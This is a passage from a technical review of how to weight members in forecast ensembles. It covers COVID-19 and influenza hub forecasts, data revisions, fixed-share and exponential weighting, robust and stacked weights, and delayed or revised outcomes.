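Until June 2021, the trained ensemble for cases relied heavily on one member, LNQ-ens1, whose weight in an early version reached 0.67. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts and found that LNQ-ens1 beat all the others on most measures. It was itself an ensemble, and its makers chose the weights by hand each week. They stopped submitting in June 2021, just before the Delta wave, so the backtest had measured the benefit of training while the Hub still had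 one outstanding member.

Even in the development period, the trained ensembles forecast cases worse than simpler ones in January 2021, when cases peaked, though they had done better in November 2020. On January 11, two members held about 80% of the weight in one trained ensemble, and its forecast for Oklahoma overshot the peak. The trained ensembles still had the better average score over the whole period, because gains in other weeks outweighed such losses.

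The progress report also tested a rule that picked, each week, the kind of ensemble that had done best so far. The rule did worse than the kind that the researchers found best in hindsight, which used weights trained on the full history of scores. This difference directly measures selection bias. For deaths, the rule still beat the median ensemble.

### Weight that arrives at the peak

In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only ensemble member to forecast rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best relative score. It kept forecasting growth as the wave began to recede, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The same happened with Omicron in January 2022, when JHUAPL-Bucky was one of the few members to predict the rise but overshot near the peak. Both times, the trained ensemble gave the successful member more weight just as its accuracy fell sharply.

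In a small example of this, one member assumes that cases will grow by the same factor as last week, and the other repeats last week's count. Cases were 100, 100 and 200 in the first three weeks. The forecast in the last column comes from whichever member was closer the week before, or from their average if they tied.

| Week | Actual cases | Growth member | Flat member | Equal weights | Last week's best |
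|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | 800 | 800 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
| 6 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| 7 | 400 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 8 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 300 | 300 |

Following last week's best member gives a perfect forecast in week 5, but its error at the peak is 800, twice that of equal weights. Its errors over the five weeks total 1,400, compared with 1,200 for equal weights. Weights chosen in hindsight could have reduced the total to 400, so the members' forecasts contained useful information that could not be identified from past scores in time.

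A four-week forecast can't be scored until four weeks after it is made, so the scores available at a peak are for forecasts made during the rise. A forecast that extends a weekly doubling for four weeks multiplies the count by 16. Ray and colleagues calculated each week's best weights after the outcomes were known and found that they were only weakly related to the next week's.

Deaths were different because they follow cases, so a member that uses reported cases can often forecast when deaths will start to rise or fall. Cases have no comparable early signal. The best members for deaths, including Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, continued to forecast well, and the trained ensemble beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week. The Hub made the trained ensemble its official method for deaths in November 2021. Turnover among the members does not explain the difference, since 34 members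 passed through the top ten for deaths and 31 for cases.

In January 2022, the team tested a limit on each member's weight, allowing only values of $\theta$ that kept the largest weight below the limit. For cases, limits of 0.2 or 0.3 greatly improved the average score, mostly near the peaks. For deaths, a limit of 0.3 made little difference. A limit of 0.1, which amounts to equal weights for the top ten, did not help either target. The Hub adopted the 0.3 limit, under which no member can determine the weighted median alone, for its trained forecasts that month. The team warns that it chose this limit after seeing the data, so the benefit is less certain than the results from the fixed test.

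No choice of weights would have made case forecasts reliable at those times. Lopez and colleagues report that the 95% prediction intervals contained the outcome less than half the time during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the Hub dropped case forecasts more than one week ahead from its official ensemble in September 2021. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts that December.

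### Weights trained on revised data

The weights depend on case and death counts that change after publication, because states report late, correct errors and sometimes change their definitions. Testing a weighting rule on the final counts gives it information from after the forecast origin, even if the test keeps the weeks in order.

Suppose 100 people die in a state in one week, but the state reports 400 deaths because it adds 300 older ones. Member A forecast 100 and member B forecast 350. On the reported count, A's error is 300 and B's is 50, so weights trained at the time would shift toward B. Months later the state moves the older deaths to their proper dates, and A's error becomes 0 and B's 250. A researcher who trains weights on the corrected series would shift weight toward A immediately. If 100 people die in the following week too, this choice improves the backtest score, although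 nobody could have made it at the time because the corrected counts weren't available.

The final figures are still the right ones for judging the forecasts. Ray and colleagues trained their weights on the figures available each week and scored the ensembles against data from May 2022. They warn that the ranking of members can change dramatically between the first and the revised data, which can give an ensemble trained on revised data a substantial advantage. Taylor and Taylor used the death counts as of January 2022 throughout. Even with this possible advantage, their two sets of score-based weights improved on the equally weighted mean by only 3.8% and 3.0% in WIS, while the median improved on it by 6.6%. For 95% intervals alone, the weighted methods were better than the median.

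Data revisions can also leak later information through the inputs to the ensemble's member models. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) re-examines Google's retrospective forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024/25 season and attributes their apparent gain to data revisions that the retrospective setup ignored. It adds that studies using the Hub's archives regularly fail to reconstruct the data that teams had when they submitted their forecasts.

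Avoiding this leak requires an archive of old versions of the data. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes one that stores each figure with the date of the event and the date of publication. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) used it in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* to train each forecast on the data available on the day it was made. In the fall of 2020, a spike in reported cases around Charlotte, North Carolina, remained in the data for weeks until a correction on October 19 removed it and changed the earlier figures too.

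McDonald and colleagues made one exception, for the volume of Google searches about loss of smell or taste, the only one of the five extra inputs they tested that clearly helped when cases were rising. They used the final figures without any delay, although Google published them at least a week late in 2020. They argue that the delay was avoidable. The improvement they measured is therefore what prompt publication could have offered, and a forecaster in 2020 would have gained less.

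Some revisions are regular enough to predict. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* reports that early figures on flu-like illness tend to be too low near the start of a season and too high toward its end. A model can correct for this before forecasting. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that forecasts the final figures from the revisions seen so far.

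### Three influenza seasons

The CDC also combines forecasts of weekly hospital admissions for influenza, using an equally weighted median. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested whether the Hub's weight formula would have improved on that median in three seasons. They compared weighted means and medians with training windows of two, four and six weeks, capped each member's weight at 0.3, and trained the weights on the data available at the time. The table shows each trained ensemble's WIS divided by that of the equally weighted median, so values below 1 mean the trained ensemble did better.

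| Trained ensemble | National 2022–23 | National 2023–24 | National 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
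| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

In every column, at least one trained ensemble beat the untrained median. This is weak evidence for training, because even if all the methods were equally good, the best of six would usually beat the median by luck. A fairer test is to choose the best method in one season and use it in the next. For the national forecasts, the four-week median won narrowly in 2022–23 and scored 1.11 the next season, while the six-week median won in 2023–24 and then scored 1.08. For the state forecasts, the winning two-week median went from 0.87 to 0.97 the next season, and the winning six-week mean went from 0.94 to 1.04, the worst of the six. In three of these four cases, the previous season's winner did worse than the untrained median.

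The trained means had the widest swings in the national forecasts. Between 2022–23 and 2024–25, the WIS ratio fell from 3.53 to 0.82 for the four-week mean and from 2.32 to 0.80 for the two-week mean. In 2022–23, the trained means had mean absolute errors about 1.4 times that of the untrained median, but WIS ratios between 2.3 and 3.6. Absolute error measures only the middle of the forecast, so the worst misses were probably in the outer quantiles, where one member's extreme value can distort a mean even if its weight is capped at 0.3.

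Frutos and colleagues suggest that the best window depends on the season. Admissions in 2024–25 had several peaks and changed quickly, which favors short windows, while longer windows suit steadier seasons in which the same models keep scoring best. A forecaster does not know in October which kind of season is coming. Weights also cannot carry over from the year before, because the teams and their models change, so an ensemble with a six-week window has no trained weights until six weeks into the season. By then much of the epidemic may be over. In 2022–23, influenza came so early that the researchers could not compare all the trained ensembles before the peak.

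The state results are more favorable to training. Both two-week ensembles beat the untrained median in all three seasons. These scores average over many places, so they depend less on a single curve. The best method's advantage shrank from 13% to 6% and then 4%. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the untrained median may remain preferable until one trained method does better consistently. They also point to rules that start from equal weights and adjust them gradually during the season.

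In Europe, missing forecasts were another obstacle. About half of the teams covered only a few countries. Ray and colleagues had picked one top ten for all of Europe, so in many countries only a few of the chosen members had submitted forecasts.

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, avoided this problem by selecting members separately for each of five countries with many forecasts. They chose the three, five, eight or ten members that had performed best over the previous four weeks, and tried equal weights and weights based on recent scores. None of these ensembles consistently beat the median of all members. The clearest improvement was for cases in Poland, which the researchers think may be due to chance.

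Becker and colleagues also tested every combination of models that had enough forecasts in common. Some small groups beat the full ensemble, but the researchers could identify them only in hindsight. Most of the benefit of combining came from the first four or so models. The researchers recommend collecting about four to six models and taking their unweighted median. Their pool contained no clearly poor models, and they note that selection might help when some models are consistently bad.

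### Weights that depend on the state of the epidemic

The forecasts of US deaths show that training the weights can work if the same members keep forecasting well. For cases, Ray and colleagues suggest letting the weights depend on conditions such as the recent trend, so that a member gains weight in the phase of an epidemic it forecasts well. Learning such a rule requires records from many waves, which do not exist for a new disease.

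Murph, Beesley and colleagues (2026), in *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting*, replace the missing records with simulated ones. Their method, epiFFORMA, learns the weights before any real data arrive:

1. Generate 60,000 artificial outbreaks from a standard model in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Some have several waves and others have seasonal ones.
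2. Cut the series at random points, more often where they change quickly, and let nine simple models forecast what follows.
3. Describe each series up to the cut with ten features, such as its recent growth, the time since the last peak and how strongly it repeats.
4. Train a set of decision trees to predict from these features which weights would give the smallest errors.

For a real outbreak, the trained program calculates the same features and immediately returns the weights. It does not need the members' past scores, so a member does not get extra weight at the peak for forecasting well at the start of a wave.

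epiFFORMA also sorts the nine forecasts from lowest to highest and assigns weights to positions in that order instead of to models. An ordinary median is a special case that puts all the weight on the middle position. After a peak, epiFFORMA can shift weight to the low forecasts, whichever models they come from. In about 40% of its forecasts, the weights were close to equal.

Murph and colleagues tested the method on 11 real datasets, including COVID-19, dengue, measles and polio. On average, its mean absolute error was 12% lower than that of equal weights, and its root mean squared error was 6% lower. Equal weights did better only for mumps and, on root mean squared error, chikungunya. The gains were largest when cases began to surge and just after a peak, the phases in which the Hub's trained weights changed too late.

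The comparison favors epiFFORMA in several ways. The equal-weight ensemble used the mean, although the Hub found the median more robust. It also left out one of the nine models, which forecasts a mirror image of the recent past and works well only at peaks. epiFFORMA could use that model when the features suggested a peak. The researchers chose the features after several rounds of experiments and preferred weighting by position partly because it had worked on real data, so some of the improvement may be selection bias.

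The real series were also revised versions, downloaded long after most of the outbreaks. Every method used the same figures, so the revisions may not change the ranking much. But epiFFORMA's features depend on the last few values of a series, which are the most likely to be wrong on the day of the forecast. One feature is the size of the latest jump, so a backlog like Ohio's would look like the start of a wave. Murph and colleagues leave comparing epiFFORMA with ensembles from forecasting competitions to future work.

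## Weighting rules that adapt or guard against the worst case

The Hub's trained weights for case forecasts gave more weight to members just as their accuracy fell. Researchers in machine learning and operations research have designed weighting rules for ensembles whose best member can change without warning. Some rules update the weights after every outcome and have a proven limit on how badly they can perform. Others choose the weights that perform best under the worst conditions the forecaster considers possible.

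### Exponential weighting and regret

Exponential weighting starts with equal weights. If member $i$ has weight $w_{i,t}$ in round $t$ and its forecast has loss $\ell_{i,t}$, its next weight is

$$w_{i,t+1}=\frac{w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{j,t}}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast weight moves toward the better members. The Hub's formula has the same exponential form but uses only the last 12 weeks, while this rule adds up losses from the whole record.

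The rule's guarantee limits its regret, which is the combined forecast's total loss minus the total loss of the member that turns out to be best in hindsight. For $K$ members, $T$ rounds and losses between 0 and 1,

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

To see why, suppose each member starts with a weight of 1, which is multiplied by $e^{-\eta\ell}$ after each round without rescaling. If the best member's total loss is $L^\star$, the final sum of the weights is at least $e^{-\eta L^\star}$, because that member's weight alone is that large. Each round also multiplies the sum by at most $e^{-\eta m_t+\eta^2/8}$, where $m_t$ is the weighted average of the members' losses in that round. Multiplying these factors over all rounds and comparing the result with $e^{-\eta L^\star}$ gives the bound. For absolute and squared errors, the combined forecast's loss is never above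 $m_t$.

The argument uses no probabilities and doesn't require the series to be stationary or a member's past accuracy to last, so the bound holds for every sequence of outcomes. With 10 members, 1,000 rounds and the best choice of $\eta$, the regret is at most 34, or 0.034 per round.

But the bound compares the rule with one member kept for the whole record, which can be a low standard. Suppose member A is exactly right for 100 rounds and then off by 1 in each of the next 100, while member B does the reverse. With absolute error, the combined forecast's loss in each round equals the weight on whichever member is wrong. If $\eta=0.5$, B's weight after 100 rounds is $e^{-50}$ times A's. Each later round multiplies that ratio by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, so B needs another 100 rounds to catch up. The combined forecast's total loss is 100.5 and each member's is 100, so the regret is only 0.5,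 within the bound of 13.9, even though the forecast was off by almost 1 for nearly 100 rounds.

### Keeping some weight on every member

The fixed-share rule of Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, adds a second step. After the exponential update has produced the weights $v_i$, each member gives a share $\alpha$ of its weight to the others. In the form used in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019), the new weights are

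$$w_{i,t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,v_i+\frac{\alpha}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}v_j.$$

With a 1% share, B's weight in the example never falls below about 2.5%. After the swap, it passes 50% within seven rounds and reaches 84% after ten, no matter how long A had been ahead.

| Rule | Total loss, no swap | Total loss, swap after round 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting | 1.6 | 100.5 |
| Fixed share, 1% | 6.5 | 13.3 |
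| Equal weights | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Best single member | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The protection adds 4.9 to the loss in the calm case, because 2.5% of the weight stays on the wrong member in every round. Equal weights do badly here only because one member is always perfect. They do much better when members have similar accuracy and partly independent errors.

Fixed share also has a stricter standard of comparison. As *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes it, someone with hindsight splits the record into segments and picks the best member for each. With $k$ switches between members, the same argument as before gives

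$$\text{regret}\le\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln K+k\ln\frac{K-1}{\alpha}+(T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right]+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

In the example, the best sequence of members has no loss, so the regret is 13.3, below the bound of 27.1. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) proves a bound of this kind for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1.

In the limit, the term for each switch falls as $\alpha$ rises, and the term for each round without a switch rises with $\alpha$. The limit is lowest at $\alpha=k/(T-1)$, the actual rate of switching, as *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) also notes. A forecaster doesn't know this rate in advance, and a backtest may misestimate it. On the first 100 rounds of the example, the best $\alpha$ is zero, which turns fixed share back into exponential weighting. A forecaster who tuned $\alpha$ on those rounds would lose 98.9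 after the swap instead of 9.3.

Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* proposes learning the share as the data arrive, which avoids a separate tuning period. The extra loss equals that of estimating the probability that a biased coin lands heads. However, a long calm stretch would still push the estimated share toward zero.

### Choosing the learning rate as outcomes arrive

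Nuthanakaluva and Gaddam (2026), in *Generalized Gibbs Ensemble Weighting for Forecast Combination*, also tune their rule while it runs. The rule gives member $m$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\eta S_m}$, where $S_m$ is the sum of its past scores. For each past case, they divide every member's squared error by the largest squared error in that case. Squared errors of 1 and 4 in a calm month become 0.25 and 1, and so do squared errors of 100 and 400 in a crisis. A few extreme periods therefore can't dominate the weights as they could in the Hub's relative scores. But a member also gets no extra weight for avoiding a disaster.

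One variant raises the weight of members whose forecasts lie far from the group's average, while Su and colleagues' method for survey forecasts lowers it.

The rule keeps a smoothed loss for each candidate setting, subtracts a bonus from the loss of settings it has rarely tried, and normally uses the setting with the lowest result next. On average, it evaluates only three or four of up to 16 settings per forecast. This removes the need to choose $\eta$ by backtest, but the memory length and bonus size are still set by hand.

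Nuthanakaluva and Gaddam first tested the rule on forecasts that 41 teams had submitted to M4, an earlier forecasting competition. They divided the series into nine groups by frequency and by how much the teams disagreed. Between them, the rule's three variants came first in five groups, compared with about three expected by chance if all ten methods in the comparison had been equally good. The test also moved from one series to the next instead of forward in time, so it did not measure how well the rule adapts to a regime change.

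The second test did move the origin forward, on hourly traffic, hourly electricity and weekly solar data. The best variant's squared error was 0.5%, 0.3% and 1.8% lower, respectively, than the best simpler method's. A different variant won on traffic than on electricity and solar, so a forecaster would have had to choose between them. On traffic, the simpler method averaged the three members with the lowest recent losses. A margin of 0.5% is small compared with the differences between seasons in the influenza tests.

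### Weights for the worst case

Minimax weighting picks the weights with the smallest worst-case error over a set of conditions that the forecaster specifies, such as the backtest windows. In the earlier example of two forecasters who might swap accuracy, windows from before and after a swap would lead to equal weights, which have a variance of 0.9925 in both periods. If every window came from before the swap, the windows would all look alike, and the rule would return the trained weight of 0.733.

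The set can also include conditions that never occurred. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026) works this out for averaging the estimated effects of a policy, and the mathematics carries over to forecasts. Suppose each forecaster may have a hidden bias, and the squares of the biases add up to at most $B^2$. In the worst case, the biases add $B^2\sum_i w_i^2$ to the mean squared error. The sum $\sum_i w_i^2$ is smallest for equal weights, so the minimax choice moves toward them as $B$ grows. With the same two forecasters and $B=1$, the best weight on the first is

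$$\frac{0.33+B^2}{0.45+2B^2}=0.543.$$

| Weight on the first forecaster | Mean squared error without bias | Worst mean squared error with bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.733 (trained) | 0.968 | 1.577 |
| 0.543 (minimax) | 0.984 | 1.488 |
| 0.5 (equal) | 0.993 | 1.493 |

The minimax weight raises error by 1.7% if there is no bias and lowers it by 5.6% in the worst case. Equal weights are within 1% of it in both cases and don't require choosing $B$. For this pair, the calculation is therefore mainly useful for explaining why shrinkage toward equal weights works.

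Boussioux, Mao and Bertsimas (2023), in *Ensemble Modeling for Time Series Forecasting*, combined a worst-case guard with weights that change over time. They used adaptive robust optimization, in which a planner fixes in advance a rule for reacting to new information and chooses the rule that does best in the worst case. Here the rule is

$$\beta_t=\beta_0+V_0z_t,$$

where $\beta_t$ holds the members' weights in round $t$ and $z_t$ lists every member's errors over the last few rounds. The matrix $V_0$ says how much each recent error changes each weight. The method estimates $\beta_0$ and $V_0$ once and then leaves them alone.

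The uncertainty set contains every change $\Delta$ to the table of past forecasts $X$ whose squared entries add up to at most $\lambda^2$. If $y$ holds the outcomes and $\beta$ the weights of all rounds, the objective is

$$\min_{\beta_0,V_0}\;\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\lambda}\;\lVert y-(X+\Delta)\beta\rVert .$$

The most damaging change pushes every miss further in the direction it already has, which adds exactly $\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert$ to the total. The problem is therefore the same as minimizing

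$$\lVert y-X\beta\rVert+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert ,$$

which is a form of ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large coefficients. The guarantee covers small disturbances in the forecasts that the members made in the past. It does not cover a new regime, and the size of the disturbances, $\lambda$, comes from a backtest.

Boussioux and colleagues tested the method on artificial series of 4,000 steps with ten members. They fitted and tuned each of 15 rules on the first 3,000 steps and scored it on the last 1,000. The table shows the root mean squared error, averaged over 30 runs, of five rules in four of the eight scenarios. Rolling ridge refits ordinary ridge weights on the latest observations.

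| Rule | No drift | Gradual drift | Periodic drift | Sudden shift after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive robust weights | 0.033 | 0.075 | 0.035 | 0.208 |
| Rolling ridge | 0.035 | 0.082 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Fixed share | 0.083 | 0.136 | 0.097 | 0.113 |
| Exponential weighting | 0.133 | 0.224 | 0.190 | 0.259 |
| Equal weights | 0.124 | 0.206 | 0.136 | 0.177 |

The adaptive robust weights had the lowest average error of all 15 rules in six scenarios. But when the members' biases jumped at step 3,400, the adaptive weights' error was four times that of rolling ridge and higher than that of equal weights. The error patterns after the jump had never occurred in the training data, and the rule for reacting to errors was already fixed, whereas rolling ridge recovered because it kept refitting.

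Exponential weighting did worse than equal weights in six of the eight scenarios. This is consistent with its regret bound, which compares it with the best single member, because an average of ten members with partly independent errors can easily beat that member. Fixed share beat equal weights in all eight scenarios, even those without drift, probably because sharing kept the weight spread over more members.

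The simulation favors regression methods because each member's forecast was the actual outcome, including its random noise, plus the member's own error. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so no real forecaster could have had an error below 0.1, but several rules reached about 0.035 by making the members' errors cancel. Elaborate weights would gain much less if the members' forecasts didn't include the future noise.

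The improvements on real data were smaller but still clear. Boussioux and colleagues combined six models of hourly wind at a Moroccan industrial site, ten models of household appliance use, and seven models of tropical cyclone strength 24 hours ahead. The table shows root mean squared errors.

| Task | Equal weights | Exponential weighting on a recent window | Ridge | Adaptive robust weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
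| Wind speed, m/s | 0.783 | 0.690 | 0.718 | 0.626 |
| Appliance energy, Wh | 79.4 | 78.8 | 76.4 | 59.4 |
| North Atlantic cyclones, knots | 12.8 | 11.5 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| Eastern Pacific cyclones, knots | 14.6 | 14.9 | 13.6 | 12.1 |

Each row uses a single split by date, so the test period may not include a regime change. The comparison also left out rolling ridge and fixed share, the natural adaptive rules to compare against. The method also adds a constant forecast to the ensemble, and the constant's weight reacts to recent errors too. The method can therefore correct an error that persists from one hour to the next, so part of the gain may come from that correction and not from better weights on the members.

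With ten members and five rounds of errors, the method has 510 parameters to estimate. On artificial data with gradual drift, its error was 0.305 when it had 200 observations for fitting and tuning, compared with 0.206 for equal weights. It needed about 1,000 observations to match rolling ridge, which the ECB's survey, with four rounds a year, would take about 250 years to collect.

Large shifts limit other adaptive schemes too. Chatterjee, Paul and colleagues (2020), in *Drift-Adjusted And Arbitrated Ensemble Framework For Time Series Forecasting*, reweighted old data so that its average matched that of the most recent data, then evaluated the ensemble's member models on the reweighted data. In their tests, which covered only two series, the ensemble improved substantially on a store's daily orders but only marginally on an artificial series whose average moved more.

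### Stacking over backtest windows

Stacking means training a second model on the forecasts of other models. In *Theoretical Guarantees of Learning Ensembling Strategies with Applications to Time Series Forecasting*, Hasson, Maddix and colleagues (2023) used it to decide how much the weights should vary across series, horizon steps and quantiles. Separate weights can fit real differences in accuracy, but each weight is then estimated from less data. Hasson and colleagues added a penalty for each kind of variation. A very large penalty on variation across series, for example, makes all series share the same weights.

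The strength of the penalties has to come from a different window than the weights. Otherwise the best penalty would always be zero, because any restriction makes the fit to the same data worse. The procedure uses three consecutive windows, each as long as the forecast horizon:

1. Train the members on data from before the first window and, for each candidate penalty, fit weights to their forecasts of that window.
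2. Retrain the members on data up to the second window, forecast it with each set of weights, and keep the penalty with the lowest loss.
3. Refit the weights on the second window with that penalty.
4. Retrain the members on all data up to the third window and forecast it with the new weights.

Hasson and colleagues proved that, given enough validation data, the stacking rule with the lowest validation loss is not much worse than the best rule in the family. The proof assumes independent observations from one distribution, which excludes the drift that makes weights hard to choose, and they note that it doesn't apply directly to time series.

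The table shows the average quantile loss on the third window for ensembles of six models, or five for the Wikipedia data.

| Dataset | Mean | Median | Best model on the second window | Stacking, no penalty | Stacking with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.062 | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Kaggle | 0.156 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.166 |
| M4 daily | 0.043 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
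| Traffic | 0.146 | 0.123 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Wikipedia | 0.387 | 0.349 | 0.334 | 0.337 | 0.319 |

Stacking with the penalty beat the mean and the median on four of the five datasets. On the Kaggle data it did 26% worse than the median, even though the penalty reduced the damage from unrestricted weights. Hasson and colleagues think they did better than earlier studies of the forecast combination puzzle because those studies used the same weights for every series and step. The number of outcomes probably matters too, since each dataset has many series and the ECB's survey has few quarters.

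Fitting the weights on many series doesn't protect against a change over time, because all the outcomes used to fit the final weights come from one window. The researchers repeated the test with random noise added to the members' forecasts, and the stacked ensembles lost little accuracy. But they kept each member's noise level the same in all three windows, so a member that was unreliable in the past stayed unreliable. The test therefore checks whether the method can find lasting differences between members, but not whether it can cope when those differences change.

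Using more validation windows helps up to a point, but the best length of history depends on the combination method as well as on the series. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) varied the number of windows from one to five. Its stacked ensemble, which combines the outputs of several stacking methods, was already the most accurate method with two windows, while a nonlinear stacking model gained most from additional ones. Picking a single model worked better with only the latest window than with more, which the paper attributes to older data being a poorer guide to the test period.

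### A safe benchmark and late outcomes

A forecaster who already has a working forecast may care more about not making it worse than about finding the best possible ensemble. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for users who cannot retrain the forecasting model, such as grid operators. It uses exponential weighting to combine three forecasts: the original, a version with a correction learned once from the training data, and a version with a correction that keeps learning from recent errors. Because the original forecast is a member of the ensemble, the regret bound limits how far the ensemble's total loss can exceed that of the original.

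The classical regret bound assumes that each loss is known before the next forecast, but a 96-step forecast can't be fully scored until 96 steps later. A similar bound holds under this delay, with the record length multiplied by roughly the length of the delay. The bound on total regret grows with the square root of this product, so a 96-step delay makes it about ten times as high, which gives little protection on a short record.

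The delay does the most damage at the start. On exchange-rate data, the correction that kept learning raised the squared error of PatchTST, a neural network, by 65%. A two-member ensemble that started with equal weights gave the corrected forecast half the weight for 96 steps and ended 5.8% worse than the original forecast. Kim and colleagues therefore first run the weighting rule on held-out past data, then start with the resulting weights. With those starting weights, the ensemble matched the original forecast.

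They tested the full method on seven datasets with four forecasting models each, including the foundation models Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM. Across the 28 cases, squared error fell by 4.0% on average, with results ranging from an 11.5% drop to a 0.15% rise. Equal weights on the same three members lowered the error by 1.5% on average but raised it by 9.1% in the worst case. These worst cases were measured, and the bound does not guarantee that they will stay this small. The 28 cases share seven datasets, so they are far from independent tests.

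Kim and colleagues replayed fixed share on the same members. With a share of 1%, its improvement was 1.41 percentage points smaller than that of exponential weighting. The improvement given up for quick recovery was large compared with an average gain of 4%. With a much smaller share, there was almost no difference between the two methods.

The warm start is a small backtest and can mislead like any other. When DLinear, a simple linear model, forecast exchange rates 192 steps ahead, only 120 past forecasts remained for fitting the correction. In four of five runs, the warm start gave the harmful version more than 96% of the weight, and the ensemble's error averaged 23% above the original forecast's. The rule later removed that weight, but it could not adjust the weights until the outcome of the first 192-step forecast was known.

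Ensemble members that keep learning cause another problem when feedback is delayed. When Kim and colleagues added a fast-learning fourth member, the ensemble did worse on one dataset than any of its members. The weights depended on how the fast learner had performed 96 steps earlier, and the model had changed by the time those weights were applied to its forecasts.

The second test used grid operators' day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand for seven European zones. The operators first report a provisional figure for actual demand and settle it up to three months later. The table shows how the ensemble changed the squared error of the operators' forecasts in four zones, depending on which figures it learned from and which the researchers scored it on.

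| Zone | Typical revision | Learns from provisional, scored on provisional | Learns from provisional, scored on settled | Learns from settled after 30 days, scored on settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6% | −57.3% | −53.2% | −46.9% |
| Denmark | 3.9% | −0.5% | +0.4% | −11.2% |
| Germany | 5.9% | −25.0% | −25.0% | −43.7% |
| Italy | 9.4% | −10.1% | +6.2% | −50.2% |

The ensemble improved forecasts in all seven zones when scored on the provisional figures, but in only four when the same forecasts were scored on the settled ones. Learning from the settled figures restored the gains in all seven zones, even with the 30-day wait, so in Italy correct outcomes were far more useful than prompt ones.

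No choice of weights could have solved the Italian problem, because the revision shifted every member's error in the same direction. Suppose the provisional figure is 100, the settled one is 109, and the members forecast 99 and 102. Any weighted average with non-negative weights that add up to one lies between 99 and 102, so it misses the settled figure by at least 7. In general, if every member has an extra error $b$, the ensemble's error is

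$$\sum_i w_i(e_i+b)=\sum_i w_ie_i+b ,$$

and the weights cannot change the last term. The same happens if a regime change pushes all the members off in one direction, as the energy shock did to inflation forecasters in 2022. Regret would be small in such a case, because the best member would be wrong too.

A correction from outside the ensemble can remove an error that all the members share, but only if the correction still holds in the future. Kim and colleagues multiplied the operators' forecasts by the past ratio of settled to provisional demand for each hour of the day. In Italy, where the ratio was stable, this cut the squared error by 82%. In Denmark, where the ratio later fell by about three percentage points, it raised the squared error by 66%.
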